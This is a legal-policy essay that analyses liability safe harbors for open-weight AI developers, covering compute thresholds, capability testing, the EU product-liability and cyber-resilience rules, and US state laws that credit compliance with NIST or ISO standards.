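Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and modeled a model's capability (C) as

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with more computing, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

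At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 6 = 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 10^26 / 36 = 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The compute required will fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. Two years from now, a developer that stays just under 10^26 operations could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1 to 50, mostly because the three model families gave different values of k, and the researchers were suspicious of the high figure from Llama 3.1.

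| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed after two years for a capability that takes 10^26 now | Time until it takes under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (lowest estimate) | 10^26 | Never |
| 4× (Llama 2) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20× (Llama 3.1) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50× (highest estimate) | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even 4× is fast compared with how quickly legislatures amend statutes. The calculation also leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the larger model's compute complicates the comparison. An open-weight developer that distills a model could fall well below a threshold that counts only its own training run.

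A cost test makes the threshold drift further as the price of compute changes. In 2024, thezvi cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations might cost $70 million. At that price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. If the price halved, the developer could use about 2.9 × 10^26. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

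In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more. Even so, if a leading company can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, an open-weight developer with similar methods could publish an equally capable model without being covered by a law that starts at that threshold.

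Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a disclosure law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

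At the central estimate, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress, and it brings in many more models. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of those will be unremarkable by then, so a fixed threshold can burden ordinary models that took a lot of compute to train and still miss dangerous ones that took less. Limiting the lower threshold to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would spare most small open-weight labs, but it would also leave out a small lab that published a dangerous model.

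### Testing capability instead

Legislators could avoid the drift by measuring what models can do. Kaplan favors something like this, but for pacing AI development, not as a condition for legal relief. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic wants to test both what a finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring, and to consider how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes.

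The same report shows why the tests should cover the finished model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A legal threshold based on pretraining loss would have treated all three alike.

But test results depend on how hard the tester tries. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that models perform better when testers let them use more computing on each task, and that modest limits understate what they can do, particularly in cybersecurity. If a low score qualifies a developer for liability relief, the developer has an obvious reason to set a modest limit. With open weights, a criminal can download the model and use as much computing on a task as they can afford.

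A single score for general capability would also miss specialized models. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicted most benchmark results fairly well but underestimated some Claude models on a coding test and overestimated several on a test with images. The same kind of error could matter a great deal for a model that is good at biology but mediocre at everything else. SB 1047's exemption had this weakness, because a developer could qualify by comparing its model's general capability with another's.

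If a thorough test cost $400,000, the rough figure used earlier for certification, testing the 103 to 306 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast would cost between $41 million and $122 million. Some results would also be wrong. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It would clear two dangerous models and flag 19 harmless ones. A regulator could correct the 19 errors by testing again, but if the two dangerous models were open, their release could not be undone.

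A legislature could keep the cost down by using a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing and exempting those that pass. This would be close to the limited duty exemption, except that the decision would come just before release instead of before training, and an outside tester would check the developer's work. An open-weight lab could meet that condition, since it still controls the model at that point. The compute threshold would need regular updating, and a small model that should be tested could still fall below it. Those errors may be tolerable if passing the test only spares a developer paperwork, but not if it also bars the clinics' lawsuit.

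## Relief for research and non-commercial releases

A legislature can also base relief on who releases a model and on what terms. A university or a volunteer might then avoid liability that a company would face for publishing the same model.

The most important rule of this kind is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes no-fault liability for defective software but excludes free and open-source programs that someone creates or distributes "outside the course of a commercial activity." Negotiators agreed on this exclusion in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to test its model, publish a report or apply to an agency.

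### What the exclusion is worth

A developer outside the directive avoids all of the following rules. Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the case is so technical that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can't disclaim this liability in its license or reduce it by blaming a hacker who exploited the defect, and it normally remains liable for ten years.

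But the exclusion wouldn't help the lab in the clinics' $40 million lawsuit, because the clinics couldn't sue under the directive. Only individuals can claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or the loss of professional data. The clinics would have to sue for negligence under national law. The directive doesn't affect such claims, whether or not the developer qualifies for the exclusion.

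The exclusion matters more in a case like that of the medication app, where a defective model injures a patient.

### What counts as commercial

The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a business, so giving a model away does not by itself make the release non-commercial. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, describe the difference between commercial and non-commercial supply.

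Uploading software to an open repository is not normally commercial, and neither is supply by a nonprofit. Charging a price is commercial, and so is requiring personal data in return for the software, unless the developer uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A release would be commercial if, for example, a lab made people agree to targeted advertising before they could download its weights.

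Another recital gives two examples of free supply that still has a business character: products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign, and products made for a publicly funded service. The second example could cover a model that a university trains to run a public health advice line.

It is less clear whether weights alone count as open-source software. The directive describes such software as having openly shared source code, whereas the AI Act's relief for open models mentions weights. Many companies publish weights without the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, expects developers of open-source AI to give detailed information about their data, as Atkinson explains. A court that followed this definition would not treat weights alone as open source.

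A non-commercial developer may not need to win that argument, because the directive applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free university model would probably fall outside it however a court classified the weights. The directive would still cover a company that sells its model, even under a fully open-source license.

### When a company builds on a free model

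Suppose the startup builds its medication app on weights that a university released non-commercially. The app recommends dangerous doses, and the injured patients are owed €3 million. The directive's recitals put this liability on the startup, even if the defect was in the university's model. The patients could not sue the university under the directive.

If the weights had come from a company acting commercially, the patients could have sued both the startup and the company, each for the full amount. If the startup had only €500,000, the patients could have collected the other €2.5 million from the company. Because the weights came from the university, they would lose that money unless they could prove that the university had been negligent.

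This arrangement gives the startup a good reason to test what it downloads, since it can't easily shift the loss to the university. The startup also knows that the model will recommend doses to patients, which the university may not know. But some patients will go uncompensated when startups fail.

Small companies that sell open models get much weaker help. A small software maker can get the companies that build on its software to agree not to seek reimbursement from it for damages, but this does not stop patients from suing it directly.

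### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The directive imposes either full product liability or none. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity rules for software and connected devices, offers partial relief, but from regulatory duties and not from damages.

Most of the act's duties take effect on December 11, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers will have to assess their products' risks, test the products regularly and usually handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. The act requires less of "open-source software stewards", organizations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but do not supply it commercially themselves. According to the European Commission, stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. They are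 not subject to administrative fines under the act.

A steward's reporting duties depend on its role. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, published in March 2026, gives examples. A foundation that only organizes events and collects donations does not have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but one that also employs engineers to work on the software must report them once it becomes aware of them. An individual who publishes free software without monetizing it has no duties under the act.

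A liability law could copy this middle tier. For instance, an organization that maintains an open model could keep its protection as long as it corrected the official copy after learning of a serious flaw. A well-staffed foundation would then have to do more than a student who uploads a model and doesn't maintain it.

### Atkinson's harbor for research

Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a much narrower safe harbor in October 2025. Atkinson had been a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data as well as their weights, and had come to think that such organizations used the word "research" to excuse too much.

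An institution would have to meet four conditions:

1. It is a nonprofit.
2. Its main purpose is scientific research, not product development.
3. It releases everything for non-commercial use only, under "share-alike" licenses, which require people who adapt the work to share their versions on the same terms.
4. It gives access only to verified researchers.

A group that didn't meet these conditions could ask a democratic body for an exemption. A developer that trained only on licensed or public-domain material wouldn't need an exemption for its data.

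The proposal is mainly a response to claims over copyright, privacy and breach of websites' terms of service. Atkinson's legal analysis does not cover tort law, so the harbor would probably not help a lab facing the clinics' negligence suit. It could be very valuable to a university worried that authors would sue over its training data.

The last two conditions make sense as a response to what Atkinson calls data laundering. Suppose a research exemption lets a nonprofit copy a million books that a company could not lawfully copy. If the nonprofit then publishes its dataset and model for any use, the company can download them. Restricting the license and verifying the recipients would make this harder.

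They also limit Atkinson's harbor to developers that give up open release as it is usually understood. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The Commission's guidance similarly does not treat software as openly shared if only a limited group can get the source code.

Gated access would, however, help protect outsiders such as the clinics. The stranger who removed the model's refusals would have had to pose as a researcher or get a copy from one, and the university would have a list of recipients to investigate. The protection would still be fragile, because a single leaked copy could make the weights available to everyone.

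### Three releases

Suppose a university publishes a model under a permissive license, a company publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service, and a volunteer fine-tunes a downloaded model and uploads the result with a donation link. The table assumes that the Cyber Resilience Act treats weights as software, which is uncertain because the act defines software as computer code.

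| Release | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act | Atkinson's research harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| University's model | Probably outside it | Steward if it supports the model over time for commercial users | Does not qualify, because anyone can download the model and use it commercially |
| Company's free weights | Uncertain | Probably a steward | Does not qualify |
| Volunteer's fine-tune | Probably outside it | No duties | Does not qualify |

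The university's position is fairly secure in Europe. Under the Commission's draft guidance, it does not matter who paid to develop open-source software, so a corporate grant would not make the release commercial. If the university also sold a version with technical support, a court might treat that version as a separate, commercial product. To qualify for Atkinson's harbor, the university would have to change its license and start verifying researchers. Those changes would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

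The company is the hardest case. Its paid hosting service is clearly commercial, and the directive covers software that customers use through the cloud. Its free weights may or may not count as commercial. In the Commission's draft guidance, a free marketplace app is commercial because users buy things through it, while a free tool whose publisher separately sells optional training is not. A file of weights seems closer to the free tool. Orrick reports that the final guidance, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, also treats a company that sells one version of its software as a steward for the free version.

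But this guidance is non-binding and concerns only the Cyber Resilience Act. That act's recitals state that supplying open-source software is not commercial if the manufacturer doesn't monetize it. The directive's recitals contain no such statement, and they mention giveaways in sponsoring campaigns. The injured patients could argue that the free weights were an advertisement for the hosting service. I doubt a court would dismiss that argument lightly.

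If the patients won that argument, the company's open license could make its position worse. The directive extends a manufacturer's responsibility to modifications the manufacturer "authorises or consents to," and an open license authorizes everyone to modify the model. If the startup's fine-tuning introduced the error about doses, the company would want to argue that the defect arose after it published the weights, but it might lose that defense because it had permitted the fine-tuning. A court may hesitate to reject the defense on that basis, since the company never knew what the startup was doing.

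The volunteer has little to worry about under either European law, as long as the donations are voluntary. If updates were available only to donors, the donations would count as a price under the Commission's draft. The stranger who removed the refusals from the lab's model would be treated just as leniently, if that person earned nothing from it. Negligence law would still apply to both.

A person injured by a volunteer's model can be worse off than one injured by a university's model inside a commercial app. If a patient downloads the volunteer's medical model and uses it at home, there is no app company to sue. The patient's family would have to prove that the volunteer was careless, and even if the family won, the volunteer might be unable to pay.

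### Whether the most used models would qualify

None of the most popular open models would likely qualify for Atkinson's harbor. Meta's Llama models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and Atkinson doubts that all of those downloads were for scientific research. Alibaba, Google and Mistral are businesses, like Meta. Ai2 is a nonprofit, but it lets companies use its models commercially.

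How the directive treats a free release depends on whether the company's indirect gains make the release commercial. Atkinson argues that Meta benefits from unpaid outsiders who test and improve its models, and from the goodwill it earns. If such gains are enough, the directive will cover most of the widely used models, but if a court requires something closer to a sale, many of them could fall outside it.

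Products that reached the market before December 9, 2026 stay under the EU's 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, every copy of a software version counts as reaching the market when its maker first offers that version. If courts applied the same approach to product liability, a company that published weights in November 2026 would remain under the 1985 directive even for a copy someone downloaded in 2030.

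### The case for special treatment

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter in support of open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported that more than 270 organizations had signed by August 3.

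The letter's signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models or depending on one supplier. They also expect outside researchers to find and fix more vulnerabilities. They concede that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but oppose a ban on open weights on those grounds. The letter does not mention liability.

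Claims about the public benefits of open-weight models could support a liability safe harbor for non-commercial releases. Suppose a university's free model is worth $50 million to its users and causes $5 million in expected harm. The university earns nothing from the model, so publishing it would lose the university $5 million if it had to pay for the harm. It would probably keep the weights private, and the public would lose a net benefit of $45 million. A company that earned $20 million from the same model could pay for the harm and still make a profit.

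This argument works well for the university but not for many of the letter's signatories, which sell chips, cloud computing or software that free models make more valuable. It also leaves the injured people paying $5 million for benefits that go mostly to others.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues instead that legal duties should follow what a developer actually knows and controls, and that openness should not be an exemption from regulation. The main example is a 2025 California law that requires operating-system providers to ask for users' ages at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux may have no user accounts. California legislators later excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a license that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it, and Colorado took a similar approach.

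These exclusions fit Slater's principle imperfectly, because a license is not a reliable sign of control. A large company could publish its operating system under an open license and still run accounts for millions of users. Under the wording Slater describes, it might not have to ask those users their ages, even though it would have the control needed to do so.

### The case against it

Atkinson replies that the difficulty of complying with a law is no defense for breaking it. If a company publishes a model that has memorized a copyrighted novel, each download may distribute the novel again. The company can't excuse this by saying it can't recall the copies, because it chose to release the model in a form nobody could recall.

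Atkinson also doubts that research requires unrestricted release. Researchers benefit from weights they can study on their own computers, since a closed model may change or disappear during an experiment. But they could get this benefit under a license that prohibited commercial or military use. Atkinson acknowledges that holding open developers to ordinary legal standards could make their work prohibitively expensive, but argues that the developers have not shown that the benefits justify leniency.

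The two sides disagree less about negligence than it may seem. Under Slater's principle, an open-weight developer has no excuse for skipping a test or ignoring a known danger before release. After release, even a strict court could hardly blame the developer for failing to monitor copies it cannot see. Atkinson's point about irreversibility is therefore a reason to expect more care before release.

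On this view, the European exclusion is a fairly reasonable compromise. It removes the developer's strict liability but still allows negligence suits against a careless developer, and a company that builds a product from the free model remains strictly liable for injuries the product causes. An immunity for all open releases would be much harder to defend, because it would also protect a developer that ignored a danger when it could still have kept the weights private.

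The exclusion's main weakness is that it applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. A nonprofit could publish weights that help people make a biological weapon and get the same relief as a student who publishes a model that writes poems. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and that it had not advocated a ban on open-weight models. A legislature could make safety testing a condition of a non-commercial harbor for only the most capable models, which would spare most volunteers and universities. European lawmakers may have a chance to consider this, since several members of the European Parliament renewed calls for AI liability rules in the fall of 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

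## Following a recognized standard as evidence of reasonable care in US state law

Some US states have offered legal protection to companies that follow a recognized standard, usually from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This suits open-weight developers fairly well, because a lab can follow a standard while it still controls its model. But most of these laws protect a developer only from actions by the state attorney general, so they would do little for the lab that the clinics are suing for $40 million.

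### Ohio's cybersecurity law

The model for these laws is a 2018 Ohio statute, codified in the Ohio Revised Code as *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. It gives businesses an affirmative defense to tort claims alleging that poor security led to a breach of personal information. To qualify, a business must maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO 27000 family and, for health care companies, the federal security rules for medical records.

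If the malware that shut down the clinics also copied their patients' records and the patients sued for negligence, clinics in Ohio that had followed the federal rules could defeat those claims. The lab could not use the same defense against the clinics, because they accuse it of releasing a dangerous model, not of failing to protect personal information.

A law like Ohio's could help small open-weight AI labs. Ohio judges a cybersecurity program by the size of the business, its resources, the cost of security tools and the sensitivity of the information, so a ten-person company doesn't need a program as extensive as a bank's. The law also covers universities and nonprofits. However, a small lab's weights can be as dangerous as a large company's, so scaling duties to the developer's resources is harder to justify for AI.

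Ohio businesses also have to keep up with revisions to the standards. If NIST published a new version of its framework on March 1, 2027, a business relying on it would have until March 1, 2028 to conform. A business can conform because it controls its own computers. An open-weight lab could update its procedures within a year, but not the copies of its model that people had already downloaded.

The Ohio defense is not easy to prove. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* notes that the business bears the burden of proof, that many of the frameworks are too general to specify what a company must do, and that they tend to lack formal certification. Vague standards would also make an AI version less valuable by lowering a lab's chance of proving its defense.

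### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, applied the idea to AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether to hire them. Developers had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment based on characteristics such as race or age. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

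Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* offered developers two protections, one of which was a presumption of reasonable care. A court would have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the act's specific duties, such as giving documentation to deployers, and with any rules the attorney general made. This presumption did not depend on an outside standard.

The act's other protection was an affirmative defense that depended partly on following a recognized framework for managing AI risks. As IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material, describes it, a developer had to discover and cure a violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise comply with such a framework. The act named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, but a developer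 could rely on another recognized framework. A developer that followed a framework but never found the violation could not have used this defense.

The requirement to cure would have created the same problem for open-weight developers as the corrections that certifiers could order under Ohio's H.B. 628. If a lab found that its hiring model gave older applicants lower scores, it could upload a corrected version, but the attorney general could argue that the violation continued wherever employers kept using the original.

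No developer was ever able to use these protections. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30 after failing to agree on a broader revision, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

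The main provisions of the law replacing Colorado's 2024 AI act start on January 1, 2027, which on paper leaves a six-month gap after June 30, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) therefore oversimplifies slightly when it concludes that the 2024 act will never take effect. The gap had little practical importance, however, because Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the old law that summer.

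### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no defense for following NIST or ISO standards. It provides that complying with the act "does not constitute a defense" to violations of other laws, and it preserves product liability claims. Shook, Hardy & Bacon argue that losing the old defenses matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. That seems right, especially since the legislature also removed the duty of reasonable care, which leaves the old presumption nothing to apply to.

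Developers get a different kind of protection, which depends on what they intended their systems to do. Suppose an employer downloads an open-weight model, uses it to rank applicants, and owes $2 million for unlawful discrimination. If the developer had advertised the model for hiring and was a quarter at fault, its share would be $500,000. If the developer had never intended, documented or marketed the model for hiring, the act's liability section would not make it responsible for the employer's use. The developer could still face separate claims under other state laws.

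This is probably more useful to an open-weight developer than the old defense, because the developer doesn't have to find and cure problems in other people's copies. Under the act, a company also no longer counts as the developer if an unaffiliated person modifies its system in a way that changes its intended use.

The act excludes general-purpose technology that answers questions in ordinary language, but only if nobody markets it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. A developer that lets people use its weights for any purpose, as the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, would have no such policy, so it could not use this exclusion and would have to rely on the act's other limits.

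A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### What Texas enacted

Texas's HB 149 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any developer whose product Texas residents use (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*), and its definition of a developer includes those who give their systems away. The law could therefore cover a lab outside Texas that publishes free weights.

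The law mainly prohibits intentional misconduct. For example, a developer may not build an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate against a protected group. The attorney general must give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The penalty for a violation that a court finds cannot be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000, and a continued violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

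Lawyers often describe HB 149 as having a safe harbor for companies that follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, for instance, treats substantial compliance with that guidance as a defense by itself. The wording in Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* is narrower. A defendant escapes liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

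1. feedback from another person, such as a deployer;
2. testing, including adversarial testing;
3. following guidelines from state agencies;
4. an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risks.

Under this wording, NIST's guidance matters only if a company finds the violation through internal review. A lab that follows the guidance carefully has no defense under this clause if it learns of the violation from the attorney general's letter. Finding the violation through testing can qualify a lab for the defense even if it has never read the guidance.

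Unlike Colorado's defense, this one doesn't expressly require the defendant to fix what it discovers. Most of the violations also require intent, and it is hard to see how a company could discover through testing that it had, for example, intentionally encouraged suicide. The defense might help a company whose employee acted without its knowledge, or a hospital that forgot to tell patients it was using AI, since that violation doesn't require intent.

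HB 149 also presumes that everyone used "reasonable care as required under this chapter," whether or not they followed a standard. This presumption has almost no effect, because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

### Prohibited uses by another person

The provision that matters most for open weights applies whether or not the defendant followed a standard. Under it, a defendant may not be found liable if "another person uses the artificial intelligence system affiliated with the defendant" in a way the chapter prohibits. If a stranger retrained a lab's model to urge its users to kill themselves, for example, the attorney general could pursue the stranger but not the lab.

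The lab probably faced little legal risk anyway, because it never intended the model to do this. The provision would be more valuable if the lab's intentions were in doubt, for example because it had published a model without any safeguards and advertised that fact. The provision could then end the case without a dispute over what the lab's staff had intended.

Read literally, the provision would protect a developer that built a model to encourage suicide, once someone else used the model for that purpose. The ban on developing such systems would then have almost no effect on published weights, since the users are almost always other people. A court would more likely hold that the developer isn't responsible for the other person's conduct but is still responsible for its own.

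None of this would help the lab against the clinics, because the defenses apply only in the attorney general's suits under HB 149. The lab's expected liability for negligence would still be $12 million. The law provides no basis for private suits over violations of "this chapter or any other law." That might stop claimants from using a violation of HB 149 as proof of negligence, but the clinics could still argue that the lab was careless without showing a violation.

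### Utah's defense for mental health chatbots

Utah protects suppliers of mental health chatbots from accusations of practicing a licensed profession unlawfully or unprofessionally. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* says that to qualify, a supplier must file a written safety policy with the state, follow it, and keep records of the chatbot's training data and foundation models. The supplier doesn't have to publish the policy, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*.

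Utah requires a supplier's policy to describe testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would, and doesn't refer to NIST or ISO. This benchmark is more demanding than most because it concerns what the product does to people as well as how the company manages risk. It may also be hard to measure, since a supplier would need to know how often therapists harm their patients.

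A startup could build a qualifying chatbot on downloaded weights if the model's developer had published enough about the training data. The developer could hardly qualify by publishing weights alone, because the policy must include ways for users to report harmful conversations and for the supplier to respond immediately if someone is in danger. The defense does not cover a negligence suit by an injured patient, but if a state extended it to legal practice, it would apply to accusations like the one Nippon Life has made against OpenAI over legal advice.

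Utah has a separate safe harbor for companies that disclose their use of generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). An open-weight developer could train its model to identify itself as AI, but anyone who fine-tuned the model could remove that behavior.

### Virginia's vetoed bill

Virginia's HB 2094 would have given NIST and ISO standards more legal force than the Texas law does. Like Colorado's first act, it required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) would have required courts to presume that a system conforming to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework met the act's related requirements, and that a developer who met those requirements had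 used reasonable care. Following a standard could therefore have given a developer much of its defense, even if it had never discovered a violation.

A separate defense protected developers that found a violation and cured it within 45 days. They also had to show the attorney general that they had mitigated any harm, which would have been difficult for a lab that didn't know who had downloaded its model.

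The bill's defenses would have saved developers little money. Penalties were at most $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a willful one, plus the state's legal costs, although each violation counted separately. The bill expressly preserved existing private claims. It also excluded most chatbots whose acceptable use policies prohibited discriminatory or unlawful content, so many open-weight developers would not have needed its defenses.

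The governor vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, according to Plural Policy (2025).

### Connecticut and other bills

Lawyers disagree about whether Connecticut enacted a similar defense in 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* describes a presumption of reasonable care for those who comply with the act. It also describes a defense for companies that discover a violation through adversarial testing, cure it within 60 days and follow NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

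But Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, write that the law, Senate Bill 5, imposes no risk assessments or internal governance duties on employers that use AI and does not address algorithmic discrimination at all. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists chatbots, hiring tools, social media and whistleblowers among its subjects, but no general duty of care for developers. A developer should not count on the defense without checking the enacted text. (The state's certification pilot is a separate part of the same law.)

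Bills in other states would give developers much more protection. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes 2026 proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with "industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet covering its training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results. Such a harbor could protect an open-weight developer from a suit by the family of a patient who received a fatal dose from the medication app. The family could dispute what best practice is for publishing weights, because some leading companies don't publish theirs.

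Other states use standards without offering legal protection for following them. For example, California requires large developers to disclose how they incorporate recognized standards, and Montana requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to consider such standards when managing risk.

| Statute | Standard | Legal effect | Who is bound by that effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data-breach law | Listed cybersecurity frameworks | Affirmative defense to tort claims | Private claimants | Enacted in 2018 |
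| Colorado SB 24-205 | NIST AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework | Defense for violations found and cured; separate presumption for complying with the act | Attorney general | Replaced before anyone enforced it |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Limits developers' liability for uses they did not intend or market | Parties to discrimination suits covered by the act | Starts January 1, 2027, unless delayed |
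| Texas HB 149 | NIST Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework | Defense for violations found by internal review | Attorney general | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Utah's chatbot law | The supplier's own filed policy | Defense to charges of unlicensed or unprofessional practice | Those bringing such charges | Enacted in 2025 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework | Presumed compliance with related duties | Attorney general | Vetoed in March 2025 |
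| Connecticut SB 5 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Signed in May 2026 |

### What following NIST's framework involves

NIST's voluntary AI framework divides risk management into four functions. An open-weight lab might put someone in charge of release decisions (govern) and record that people who download the model will be able to remove its safeguards (map). It would then test the model without those safeguards (measure) and decide what to do about the results (manage).

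Suppose the stripped model completes 12 of 20 malware tasks. Under the framework, each organization decides how much risk to accept, so the lab has to judge for itself whether 12 is too many. A lab that kept the weights private and one that published them and recorded its reasons could both reasonably claim to have followed the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 would be easier to use in court, because an outside auditor can certify that an organization meets it, and the judge can look at the certificate. But the certificate covers the organization's system for managing AI, so a lab could hold one certificate while publishing 20 models of very different risk. Virginia's bill referred to AI systems that conform to these standards, although the standards mostly describe what organizations do.

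*Catastrophic Liability* calls NIST's framework a strong foundation but recommends six improvements drawn from nuclear safety. It cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where officials could satisfy formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable evidence. The improvements include guidance on avoiding this pattern and a requirement that developers document how and why they traded one risk against another. Such documentation would help a court understand a decision to publish weights, but it wouldn't establish how much risk was acceptable.

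### Whether a process standard can show that a release was safe

A negligence case depends on whether the lab took reasonable care. A lab that followed a process standard by looking for dangers, recording them and having someone senior weigh them has good evidence that it did. Following the standard doesn't show that a particular model was safe to release, since a lab can follow every step and still publish a model that makes serious crimes much easier.

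The clinics would mostly be challenging the lab's decision to publish the weights despite the known risk. Evidence of a careful process is relevant to that decision but doesn't justify it. If the lab's tests showed that the model would probably cause $40 million in damage and bring the public only $5 million in benefits, publishing it would be unreasonable however well the lab had documented its reasoning.

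This problem is less serious in Ohio. A cybersecurity program is meant to keep hackers out of a company's own systems, and frameworks such as NIST's catalog of security controls include fairly specific precautions. If a company took those precautions and a hacker still got in, it is at least plausible that the company wasn't to blame. Open-weight developers have no comparable list for deciding which models they may publish.

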